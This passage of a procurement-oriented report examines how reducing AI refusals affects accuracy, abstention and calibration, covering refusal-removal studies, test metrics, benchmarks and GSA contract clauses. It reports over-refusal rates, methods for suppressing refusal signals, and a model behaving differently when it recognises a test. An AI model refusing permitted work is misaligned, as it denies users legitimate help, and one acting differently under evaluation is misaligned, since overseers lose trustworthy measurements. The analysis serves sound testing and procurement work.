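Telling a model that its user is authorised may increase refusals. In the same study, models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned the user's authority or role, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove the claim of authority, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. The experiment covered only what users typed. A statement in the operator's standing instructions might work better, but a buyer should test that before relying on it.

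EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that public models refuse too much. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presented the company's own model as a match for GPT-5 on military tasks. But the company also published a refusal rate of 96.7 percent for its model, even though a rate that high could discourage buyers. The OpenAI model it was built from refused 97.0 percent, so training on military subjects barely changed the refusal rate.

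### The cost in accuracy

When EdgeRunner altered this model to refuse less, its answer rate on the veterans' questions rose from 3.0 to 69.5 percent. Its scores fell by about 2 percent on average across ten military tests and by 13 percent on a public truthfulness test. These falls are relative, so a model that had answered 60 out of 100 truthfulness questions correctly would now answer about 52 correctly.

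A 2 percent loss might be acceptable for a model that had been nearly useless on these questions, but the loss grew steeply as the company reduced refusals further. At an answer rate of 93 percent, the average loss on military tasks was 14 percent. The loss was only 4 percent on a cybersecurity test but 28 percent on one about personnel matters, so an average can obscure serious damage to performance on a particular job. FitzGerald and colleagues examined cases that the original model got right and a heavily altered one got wrong. The altered model's reasoning was wrong more often but as long as before, so a user would have had no obvious sign that anything had changed.

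The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, consists of multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions in subjects such as health, law and finance. A lower score means the model chooses common falsehoods more often. This is a warning about accuracy, but it does not measure calibration, because the scoring does not use the model's stated confidence.

Another EdgeRunner question set comes closer to the problem of the missing fuel levels. The company used an AI model to write its 1,047 military questions, and many contain invented terms or leave out essential facts. One is about weaknesses in "the carrier's electromagnetic warfare suite" but doesn't specify the carrier. The altered model answered 76 percent of the set, and none of its responses were scored as citing a lack of information. Two public models, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on, cited a lack of information about 12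 percent of the time.

This looks bad for the altered model, but it doesn't prove that the alteration damaged it. Some of its answers may have pointed out the missing fact without using a phrase that the software recognised, and the researchers did not count how many questions were unanswerable. The original model doesn't provide a usable baseline either, because it refused 95 percent of the set and nobody knows how often it would have abstained if it had not refused.

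### Do abstention and refusal share machinery?

Reducing refusals might lower accuracy because a model uses some of the same internal mechanisms to refuse and to abstain. Researchers investigate this by comparing a model's internal activity on questions it answers and questions it declines, then altering that activity to see whether the behaviour changes.

An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), identified internal signals that indicate whether a model recognises a named thing and can recall facts about it. Changing these signals could make a model decline questions about things it knew, or make up details about things it did not know. The signals were present before the developer trained the model to hold conversations, and that training appears to have led the model to use them when deciding whether to decline. A model's ability to say "I don't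 know" therefore depends on specific internal signals that a later change to the model could disturb.

In the experiment described earlier, Lim and colleagues identified the abstention signal using only harmless material, namely passages with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises. Before they suppressed the signal, three models declined nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Afterwards, the models answered between 72 and 100 percent of them. The researchers also tried to exclude the part of the signal that overlapped with refusal, which weakened the effect in two models but did not eliminate it in any of the three.

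*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on weakening refusals. It compares three reasons for declining to answer: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a conflict with human values. The study used pairs of questions that differed in only one phrase, such as a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about an invented novel. Changing the signal for value-based refusals also changed how the model handled ambiguous questions and gaps in its knowledge.

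In one example, the researchers asked the model who played an invented character in a real film. The model said that it didn't recall any such character. After the researchers weakened its value-based refusals, it named an actress it had made up. This failure should worry a military buyer because weakening a content restriction also stopped the model from catching a false premise in a harmless question. This is a single example from a model far smaller than the ones the Department buys, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

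The studies report different amounts of overlap between the two signals, on a scale where 1 means the signals point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Study | Models compared | Overlap between refusal and abstention |
|---|---|---|
| *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* | Three models, each in two versions | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Three models | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | One model, for these figures | 0.19 for missing knowledge, 0.09 for ambiguity |

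Part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports the overlap at the stage of processing where it was greatest, while Itai and colleagues compared the stages where their changes had the most effect. The teams also used different models and questions. A vendor could therefore cite a low figure to argue that removing refusals is safe, and a critic could cite a high one to argue that it is not. Neither figure is enough to establish whether removal is safe, since Itai and colleagues found side effects even where the overlap was small.

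The study with the highest figures also had the most careful design. It used 213 sets of four questions on the same topic and in nearly the same words. In each set, one question was unanswerable, one was improper to answer, and the other two were acceptable versions of those. For instance, a set might ask how to find the phone number of an invented person, a private individual, and two public offices. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from a model's internal activity was right 80 to 86 percent of the time when tested on refusals caused by missing knowledge. A classifier trained on refusals caused by missing knowledge and tested on safety refusals was right only 58 to 63 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

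The researchers conclude that whether a model declines is determined before its reason for declining. If so, a change aimed at declining in general would affect both kinds of behaviour. To remove only refusals, a developer would have to target the later stage, where the reasons separate. The researchers did not test whether that works.

### Truthfulness training and safety training

Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it, so studies of training are closer to what a vendor would do. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested how trying to make a small model more truthful affects its refusals. They raised the model's score on TruthfulQA from 14.4 to 26.1 percent, but the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from under 1 percent to 75 percent on one test and 67 percent on another. A gentler change raised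 the truthfulness score only to 15.6 percent, and unsafe answers stayed below 3 percent.

EdgeRunner's model refused less and did worse on TruthfulQA, which contradicts the idea that refusals make models less truthful and that removing them would improve accuracy. Together, the two studies suggest that a change aimed at either refusals or truthfulness can damage the other, whether the developer is trying to increase or reduce the targeted behaviour, which complicates the policy argument for both sides.

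This damage can be avoided. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained their model on ordinary common-sense questions while protecting the parts of the model linked to refusal. Its average score on seven tests rose from 67 to 75 percent, and unsafe answers stayed below 1 percent. A developer might be able to reverse the method by protecting abstention while reducing refusals, but the researchers did not try this.

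The order of training seems to matter too. In the study of 213 question sets, models taught to abstain first and then to refuse kept their general ability and their accuracy on factual questions. Both fell substantially when the order was reversed. A military buyer could reasonably ask a vendor when in training it taught the model to abstain, and what it did to the model afterwards.

All of this work used fairly small models with public weights. Larger commercial models may or may not separate the two behaviours better, and only their developers can examine them in this way. An outside buyer has to rely on tests of what the model does.

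### Newer models

EdgeRunner's study and ARMOR predate the models released later in 2026. Vendors' own reports on some of those models show accuracy and refusals changing separately. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more harmless requests on cyber-related coding tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models while still handling harmful requests safely. Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, though Anthropic found that it gave undesirable replies to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

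These results are encouraging because they suggest that a vendor can reduce needless refusals without removing every limit. But each comes from comparing whole models that differ in many ways, so none isolates the effect of refusing less. They also concern civilian use, and a model that refuses fewer "benign" requests will not necessarily refuse fewer requests to plan an airstrike.

Keeping content restrictions out of the model's weights may be a safer way to separate them from calibration safeguards. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5, the public version, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 with additional safeguards. If a restriction is applied only by a runtime filter, a developer can remove it without retraining the model, which leaves the model's knowledge and its expressions of uncertainty unchanged. Removing the filter would not remove refusals already trained into the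 underlying model.

Filters can also distort accuracy tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 percent. If a buyer removed such a filter and the score rose, the increase might come only from testing a different model. Test records should therefore identify which model produced each answer.

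### What a buyer should ask for

A single answer rate can make a damaging change look like a success. Suppose a tester gives a model 200 questions about supplied field reports. The reports answer 100 of them and lack the necessary fact for the other 100. These invented results show what might happen when the vendor reduces refusals:

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 38 | 88 |
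| Answerable: wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Answerable: refused | 60 | 2 |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 35 | 20 |
| Unanswerable: made up an answer | 5 | 78 |
| Unanswerable: refused | 60 | 2 |

The answer rate rose from 22.5 to 88 percent, and the officer got 50 more right answers, but also 78 made-up facts instead of five. A buyer who saw only the answer rate would have accepted the change. Some increase in made-up facts was to be expected because the model responded to questions it had previously refused, so a fairer comparison excludes refusals. Among the unanswerable questions that remain, the model abstained on 35 of 40 before the change and 20 of 98 afterwards.

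Even that comparison could mislead, because the 40 questions that the original model did not refuse may have been unusually easy. The tester should add harmless questions with the same gap in the evidence. For example, to match a question about which enemy fuel depot is fullest, the tester could ask which of a base's heating-oil tanks is fullest and supply reports that give no levels. The original model should not refuse such a harmless question, so its answer provides a proper baseline. If the altered model invents oil levels when the original did not, the change has damaged abstention.

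Before accepting a model that refuses less, a buyer should ask for these results from both versions, on the same questions and with the same settings:

- refusals, deflections and blank replies, counted separately;
- the share of answerable questions that the model gets right;
- abstentions and invented answers when a necessary fact is missing;
- corrections of false premises;
- how often the model is right at each level of confidence it states;
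- scores for each military task, as well as the average.

The buyer should also test any refusals it wants to keep. Lim and colleagues recommend checking refusals whenever a developer changes abstention, and checking abstention whenever a developer changes refusals. A vendor that offers only a lower refusal rate has demonstrated only the part that is easiest to achieve.

If there is enough money and time, training a model for military work from an early stage looks better than altering a finished one. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend this approach and regard alteration as a stopgap. They would leave out training data that teaches a model to refuse military requests but keep many other safety behaviours, such as those against harassment or revealing personal information. EdgeRunner would profit from this advice, and its paper does not test a model built this way. Its larger model, EdgeRunner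 Medium, answered 64 percent of the veterans' questions without alteration. But the company built it from a different public model and gave no score for the original, so the result may be due to the original model.

If the developer's only target in purpose-built training is zero refusals, discarding every example of a model declining would also discard the examples that teach it to abstain. The training should therefore include plenty of military questions that a model ought to answer, as well as questions with missing evidence or a false premise. A model trained that way could learn to rank fuel depots for a strike and still flag when the reports it is given lack fuel levels.

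## Measuring hallucination, overconfidence and premise checking

A buyer who asks a vendor for test results also has to specify how to calculate them, because testers can score the same replies in very different ways. Five measures cover most of what calibration safeguards are supposed to do.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Calibration error | The gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, averaged over all answers |
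| Brier score | The average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one |
| Error rate among answered questions | Wrong ÷ (right + wrong) |
| Abstention rate | Abstentions ÷ (right + wrong + abstentions) |
| Detection rate | False premises the model points out ÷ all questions with a false premise |

None of these formulas includes refusals. The tester should calculate separate abstention rates for questions that can and can't be answered from the sources, because a single rate might not show that a model abstains on the wrong questions.

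### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model gives 200 answers with 90 percent confidence and 140 of them are right. Its accuracy is 70 percent, 20 points below its stated confidence, so it is overconfident. Luck is not a believable explanation for that gap over 200 answers. It would be believable over ten answers, because a model that really is right 90 percent of the time would get seven or fewer of them right about 7 percent of the time.

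Most models express several levels of confidence, so the tester calculates the gap at each level and weights it by the number of answers there. The calibration error is Σ(*n* ÷ *N*) × |*a* − *c*|, where *n* is the number of answers at one level, *N* is the total number of answers, *a* is the share of answers at that level that are right and *c* is the stated confidence. If the same model also gave 100 answers at 60 percent confidence and got 70 right, its calibration error would be (200 × 20 + 100 × 10) ÷ 300, or about 17 points. The formula uses absolute values so that the model's underconfidence on one set of answers does not partly cancel its overconfidence on the other.

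A model can have no calibration error and still be unhelpful. If it attaches 70 percent to everything and is right 70 percent of the time, an analyst has no idea which answers to check. The Brier score, on which lower is better, picks up this weakness. At 90 percent confidence each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the 200 answers above average 0.25. Here is what happens if the answers stay the same and only the stated confidence changes:

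| Stated confidence in the same 200 answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all of them (140 right) | 20 points | 0.25 |
| 50% for all of them | 20 points | 0.25 |
| 70% for all of them | 0 | 0.21 |
| 95% for one hundred (95 right) and 45% for the rest (45 right) | 0 | 0.15 |

The overconfident model does no better than one that gives every answer a 50% chance of being correct. An analyst would want the model in the last row because it shows which hundred answers need checking.

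Developers can use the Brier score in training as well as testing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain that rewarding a model only for right answers during training often worsens its calibration and makes it hallucinate more on other kinds of question. When they added a Brier term to the reward, both accuracy and calibration improved. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor whether its training penalises confident errors.

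### Why the answer rate misleads

Imagine two systems that face the same 1,000 questions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 850 | 780 |
| Wrong | 150 | 20 |
| Abstained | 0 | 200 |
| Answer rate | 100% | 80% |
| Error rate among answered questions | 15% | 2.5% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 850 | 780 |
| Score if each error costs 9 points | −500 | 600 |

B is much better if a wrong answer sends a convoy to an empty depot, but a buyer who looks only at the answer rate or the number of right answers would choose A.

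The 9-point penalty corresponds to a required confidence of 90%. As noted earlier, a model that loses *c* points for each wrong answer should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), and abstain otherwise. A buyer may find it easier to start from the confidence *t* that the job requires. Setting *c* ÷ (1 + *c*) equal to *t* and solving for *c* gives a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

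A 90 percent threshold gives the penalty of 9 points, and a 99 percent threshold gives 99. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes this rule for AI benchmarks generally. One of the paper's examples mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a 75 percent threshold; the formula gives 3.

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has no penalty for wrong answers, so a guess always scores at least as well as "I don't know", however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who compete on those benchmarks are in effect training their models to guess.

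Their remedy is to state the threshold in the question, which tells the model how heavily a mistake counts against it. Testers can also use this to test models that never state a percentage, by running the same questions with thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent. The model should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and the share of its answers that are right should stay above the threshold. If it answers just as many at 90 percent as at 50 and is right no more often, it is either ignoring the instruction or unable to tell which of its answers are likely to be right.

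The threshold should depend on the job. Compared with B, A gave 70 more right answers and 130 more wrong ones. If all of those came from the 200 questions on which B abstained, A was right on 35 percent of them. B is therefore the better system at any threshold above 35 percent. A mechanic who wants ideas about why a radio has failed might accept a lower threshold, and so be better served by A, because testing a bad suggestion takes a few minutes.

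### Premise checks and false alarms

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which premises are false. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives the instructions for an AI grader. The grader receives the question, its false assumption, the correct information and the model's reply. It returns 1 if the reply challenges the assumption, even implicitly, and 0 if the reply proceeds as though the assumption were true. The detection rate is the average score across all questions. For a military test, analysts who know the subject would have to write the false assumptions and the corrections.

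*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes earlier work on health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. Tests of models meant for officers should therefore include both mild versions of a question ("Are there three depots?") and forceful ones ("Rank the three depots we confirmed yesterday"), which officers are more likely to write.

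A model could score 100 percent for detecting false premises by disputing every premise. The tester therefore also needs a false-alarm rate, the share of questions with true premises that the model wrongly challenges. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak premise checking makes a model worse at ordinary questions.

Even when a model has a low false-alarm rate, most of its warnings can be wrong. Suppose 40 of 1,000 questions contain a false premise, and a model detects 90 percent of them but also challenges 5 percent of the 960 sound questions. It gives 36 correct warnings and 48 mistaken ones, and officers would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

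### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a buyer wants to show that a model fails less than 1 percent of the time, and the model gets every test item right. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of no failures in *n* independent items would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5 percent when *n* is 299. So 299 correct answers in a row support the claim with 95 percent confidence.

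Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives roughly the number of test items a system must pass without a failure to show that its true rate is lower. Showing a rate below 5 percent takes 59 items, and showing one below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. If the buyer allows one failure, the test for 1 percent grows to 473 items.

A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would pass a clean-run test of 299 items, which allows no failures, only 22 percent of the time. A vendor with a decent model should therefore prefer a longer test that allows some failures. The buyer should not allow unlimited retakes, because a model that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing on a single attempt but a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

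The calculation assumes that the items are independent, and test writers often break this assumption by rewording one question several times. Results from *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November 2026, show how much this matters. Its 544 questions, which most people find easy, form 136 families of four closely related questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report that the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but answered all four questions correctly on all four tries in only 80.5 to 92.4 percent of the families.

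Those lower figures are still better than independent tries would produce. If every try had a separate 97 percent chance of success, a model would get all sixteen right only about 61 percent of the time. The failures must therefore cluster in certain families, so sixteen tries at one family provide much less evidence than sixteen unrelated questions. Suppose a vendor reports no failures on 300 items that consist of 75 questions in four wordings each. If the model always gets all four wordings of a question right or all four wrong, the result shows only that the failure rate is below about 4 percent.

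The calculation also assumes that the test items resemble a random sample of what users will ask, that the grader catches every error, and that the model in the field is the one that was tested. But soldiers will ask about places and weapons that the test writers did not think of, and the vendor may replace the model within months.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse. The audit covered conduct rather than factual accuracy, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to hallucination.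 Still, a sensible tester would make test items look like real requests and mix some into ordinary use.

### What leading models score in 2026

The most useful public test of hallucination is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It asks hard factual questions about fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. An error subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

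The best models scored only slightly above zero when the test launched in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the version revised in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The improvement is larger than these scores suggest because the revision removed questions that had become too easy.

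A buyer with a higher threshold should not rely on that ranking. The published figures are detailed enough to work out roughly what two of these models would score if an error cost 9 points:

| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Abstained or partly answered | 37 | 10 |
| Error rate among answered questions | 7% | 24% |
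| Net score, error costs 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Net score, error costs 9 | about 18 | about −130 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, and Carbon is better at abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong. Their scores are fairly close when each error loses 1 point, but at a 90 percent threshold Fable would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. That comparison is a little unfair to Fable, because neither model was told that each error would lose 9 points, and Fable might have answered less often if it had been. *Behold Mythos!* reports a similar profile for the earlier Claude Fable 5, which ranked first for factual recall and 15th for avoiding hallucination.

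The term "hallucination rate" can also mislead. Artificial Analysis divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to get right, including those on which it abstained. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4 percent, and Carbon has 11 percent. System A from the earlier example, which never abstains, would have a rate of 100 percent even though 85 percent of its answers are right. A low rate doesn't make a model useful either. On an earlier 2026 version of the leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that was far from the top for knowledge.

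The newest results on consistency come from Humanity's First Exam. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon, answering correctly on every try for just over 92 percent of the question families. The exam includes only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so these scores understate how reliable the models are on easy questions. A military buyer should pay more attention to where the errors occurred. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than with text, so a model that reads reports well may still miscount the trucks in a photograph.

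The best-known test of premise checking is Peter Gostev's BullshitBench. According to Steel.dev, the March 2026 version has 100 nonsensical prompts on software, finance, law, medicine and physics, which use tricks such as plausible frameworks that don't exist. Until late 2025, models accepted the nonsense at least half the time. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that Claude models then began to push back on more than 70 percent of prompts, well ahead of GPT and Gemini. Those figures predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so they are a poor basis for choosing a vendor now.

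The reply that earns BullshitBench's top mark also differs from the one an officer needs. Arena explains that a model earns the mark by identifying the question as incoherent and declining to engage. An officer who has miscounted the depots still wants the real ones ranked, but a grader who followed the benchmark's wording strictly might give only partial credit to a reply that ranked them.

Military staff work relies more on supplied documents than on general knowledge, and one civilian test is similar. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark with 120 private tasks, in which graders check each piece of work against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A defence office could use the same rule for intelligence summaries, but it would first have to define "material".

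### Old reports and enemy deception

Civilian tests generally assume that the right answer doesn't change over time and that nobody has tampered with the evidence. Suppose a report from Monday lists 40 vehicles at a river crossing, and on Thursday an officer asks how many are there now. A model that replies "40" and cites the report would pass a citation check. A better reply would give the date of the count and warn that the vehicles have probably moved.

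A tester can measure whether a model adjusts its confidence as its evidence ages by using old intelligence files whose later history is known. The model receives the reports up to a certain day and answers questions about the situation six hours, three days and two weeks later. The tester then calculates the calibration error for each delay. If the share of right answers drops from 90 to 50 percent while the stated confidence stays at 90 percent, the model is not allowing for the age of its evidence.

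A search tool helps the model only if there is newer information to find. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search is inconclusive. They also show that models tend to make errors on prompts unlike their training data, and that after the first stage of training, a model's hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that appeared only once in that data. Details of an enemy's units are likely to be rare in public text, so scores on civilian facts may overstate how accurately a model answers questions about those units from memory.

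Errors caused by enemy deception are harder to test for. Suppose six field reports describe fuel trucks arriving at the northern depot, but all six observers saw the same convoy, which the enemy had staged. The model cites the reports accurately and invents nothing, but wrongly concludes with 95 percent confidence that the depot is full. It should have treated the six reports as closer to one piece of evidence than to six, because they all describe the same convoy.

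Testers can check this in military exercises, where the officers playing the enemy can plant decoys and false radio traffic. They should compare the model's confidence on planted and genuine evidence, and check that it doesn't start to dismiss genuine reports as tricks. Even then, the test-size calculation fails, because it estimates how often a model errs on randomly chosen items, whereas an enemy looks for items that cause errors and reuses them. A model that fails on 1 percent of random photographs could fail every time on one kind of painted decoy. Testers can report which deceptions the model withstood, but they cannot infer from those tests, however many the model passes, how it would handle deceptions the enemy has not yet invented.

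### Forecasts and plans

Many of the outputs commanders want can't be checked against a right answer when they need them. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, argues that measures such as calibration work well for descriptions, such as identifying enemy vehicles, and are least helpful for plans, predictions and judgments of enemy intent. It borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have none. Even a plan's outcome may not show whether the plan was good, because the best available plan can fail and one based on a coincidence in the data can succeed.

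This is persuasive about plans but too broad about predictions. If a model gives a 70 percent chance that a brigade will cross a river by Friday, a tester can check on Saturday whether it did. Weather forecasters have long used the Brier score to grade forecasts like this. The tester needs a clear event, a deadline and enough forecasts to average over.

The last of these is difficult in war. A campaign doesn't include 299 independent river crossings. A forecast can also change what happens. If the commander destroys the bridge because of it, nobody will find out whether the brigade would have crossed. Past wars offer more cases, but the model's training data may include their outcomes. Exercises avoid that problem, though the opposing players may not behave as a real enemy would. Forecasts of enemy intent are even harder to check, because the enemy's actual intentions may never become known.

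A tester can check many of the claims in a plan even though the plan as a whole has no answer key. A plan to move a battalion depends on the length of the route, the fuel each vehicle burns, the weight a bridge can bear and whether any report supports the claim that the road is open. The measures above all apply to these claims. A plan with an invented load limit for the bridge fails, however sensible its general idea.

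Experienced officers should judge whether the plan is wise, preferably without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Expert grading can find faults that factual tests miss. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion, from a trial of biology work assisted by Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the relative importance of technical details. It tended to overrate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A staff officer would want to know whether a model similarly overrates minor variations on old plans.

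Pfaff would rather assess the whole team of people and machines on whether, over repeated decisions, it notices relevant changes, explains them plausibly and adapts. The commentary sets no pass mark, so it is more useful for designing exercises than for accepting or rejecting a product. Pfaff also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. Tests of the model alone cannot detect this problem, but a tester can measure it by planting known errors in a model's output during an exercise and counting how many the staff catch.

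## Writing separate clauses for the two kinds

Test results give a buyer no rights unless the contract attaches consequences to them. The fullest public example of such terms for AI comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies order from. GSA is a civilian agency, and its clause does not govern agreements the Department negotiates for itself. But some military offices will still encounter the clause, because the Pentagon uses GSA's contracts extensively, according to comments from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group.

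GSA published a draft in March 2026, a revision in June and a final text that took effect on 19 October. The final text is a "class deviation", a change an agency can make to its own buying rules before formal rulemaking.

### From the March draft to the final text

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came close to separating the two kinds of safeguard. One paragraph gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The same paragraph barred the system from refusing work because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though it expressly did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. Another paragraph required the contractor to make "commercial efforts" to ensure the system was truthful and acknowledged uncertainty.

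Unlike a ban on declining any lawful request, this wording allowed a model to abstain when it lacked evidence, because abstaining for that reason is not applying a discretionary policy. The draft also let the parties to an individual order renegotiate the licence and the bar on refusals, but not the paragraph on truthfulness.

| Term | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and scope of the contract or order | No reported return to "any lawful purpose" |
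| Refusals based on vendor policy | Barred, but no duty to retrain | Bar removed | No reported return of the bar |
| Truthfulness and uncertainty | "Commercial efforts to ensure" | "Ensure" | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Notice of weaker guardrails or truthfulness | Within 7 days of identifying the change | 7 days, or as soon as practicable in an emergency | 7 days |
| Government testing | Own benchmarks, at any time, with no duty to disclose them | The same, but the government must explain an adverse finding | Own benchmarks, at any time |
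| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing a system | No cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | 25 percent of the affected order |

GSA treated the two kinds of safeguard differently. After one round of comments, it dropped its demand for freedom from vendors' restrictions. It tightened its demand for truthfulness in June, then softened it in the autumn.

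### Comments on the refusal bar and the accuracy duty

Much of the criticism in the spring was about lawful use. JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* connected the licence to the Department's dispute with Anthropic, which had objected to a similar term. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concerns". Nextgov/FCW's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks in GSA’s draft AI procurement* (2026) reported the group's examples, which included a system that ends up psychologically profiling benefits applicants and one that screens employees for loyalty. An agency might start either in good faith and still break the vendor's terms and violate civil liberties.

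Other critics attacked the bar on refusals itself. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and its co-signatories called it contradictory to forbid refusals without requiring retraining. To comply with both terms, a vendor could try removing its filters and standing instructions and leaving the weights alone, but the model might still refuse because of its training. The system would then violate the draft, and the vendor would have no duty to retrain the model, which would be the only fix.

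The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239 7001* (2026) objected that the bar "conflates responsible safety guardrails with arbitrary refusals". The coalition added that a company sometimes sets a limit because its own testing has shown what a system can and can't do. This is the strongest objection to the phrase "discretionary policies", because a vendor may write reliability limits and moral limits into the same policy document, and the phrase identifies where a limit is written down but not the reason for it.

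In June, GSA removed both the licence for any lawful purpose and the bar on refusals, according to a law firm's note to clients, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The new licence was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It also covered only the model's commercially available features. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence.

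The June revision made the accuracy requirement stricter. Contractors had to "ensure" truthfulness, and commercial efforts were no longer enough. The Business Software Alliance replied that nobody can guarantee factual accuracy from "inherently probabilistic" systems and asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts. GSA's final text requires "reasonable efforts".

GSA also removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", a label the earlier drafts had used for both truthfulness and political neutrality. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes Tillipman welcoming the change and calling the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". That criticism is fair for a duty to be neutral, which nobody can measure without first agreeing what neutral means. It is less fair for a duty not to invent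 facts, but GSA had put both duties in the same paragraph and softened them together.

### What a military buyer can copy

The testing right is worth copying. GSA can use its own benchmarks to test a system as deployed and configured for its users, and the contractor must help. A score from a vendor's demonstration model would not show how an integrator's instructions or a filter had affected accuracy.

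Trial access to new models is also worth copying, but it needs strengthening. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. Zava (2026) warns in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* against reading this as a guarantee. If another company controls the model's retirement, as is often the case when the government buys through an integrator, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor.

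The notice term requires the contractor to report a change that weakens guardrails or makes outputs less truthful, but it does not mention a change that adds a restriction. This gap matters more to an army than to a civilian office. The Department could argue that new refusals are a loss of performance, which the term does cover, but it would be simpler to require notice of added restrictions too.

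The accuracy duty is the weakest part, because a vendor that makes reasonable efforts meets it even if its model often invents citations. The wording on uncertainty is also unclear. As Will quotes it, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to configure the model to answer factually, "and must acknowledge uncertainty" where information is incomplete. Read literally, this requires the contractor to acknowledge uncertainty, and a lawyer could argue over whether "reasonable efforts" applies to that part.

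### Calibration: specification, test, warranty and retest

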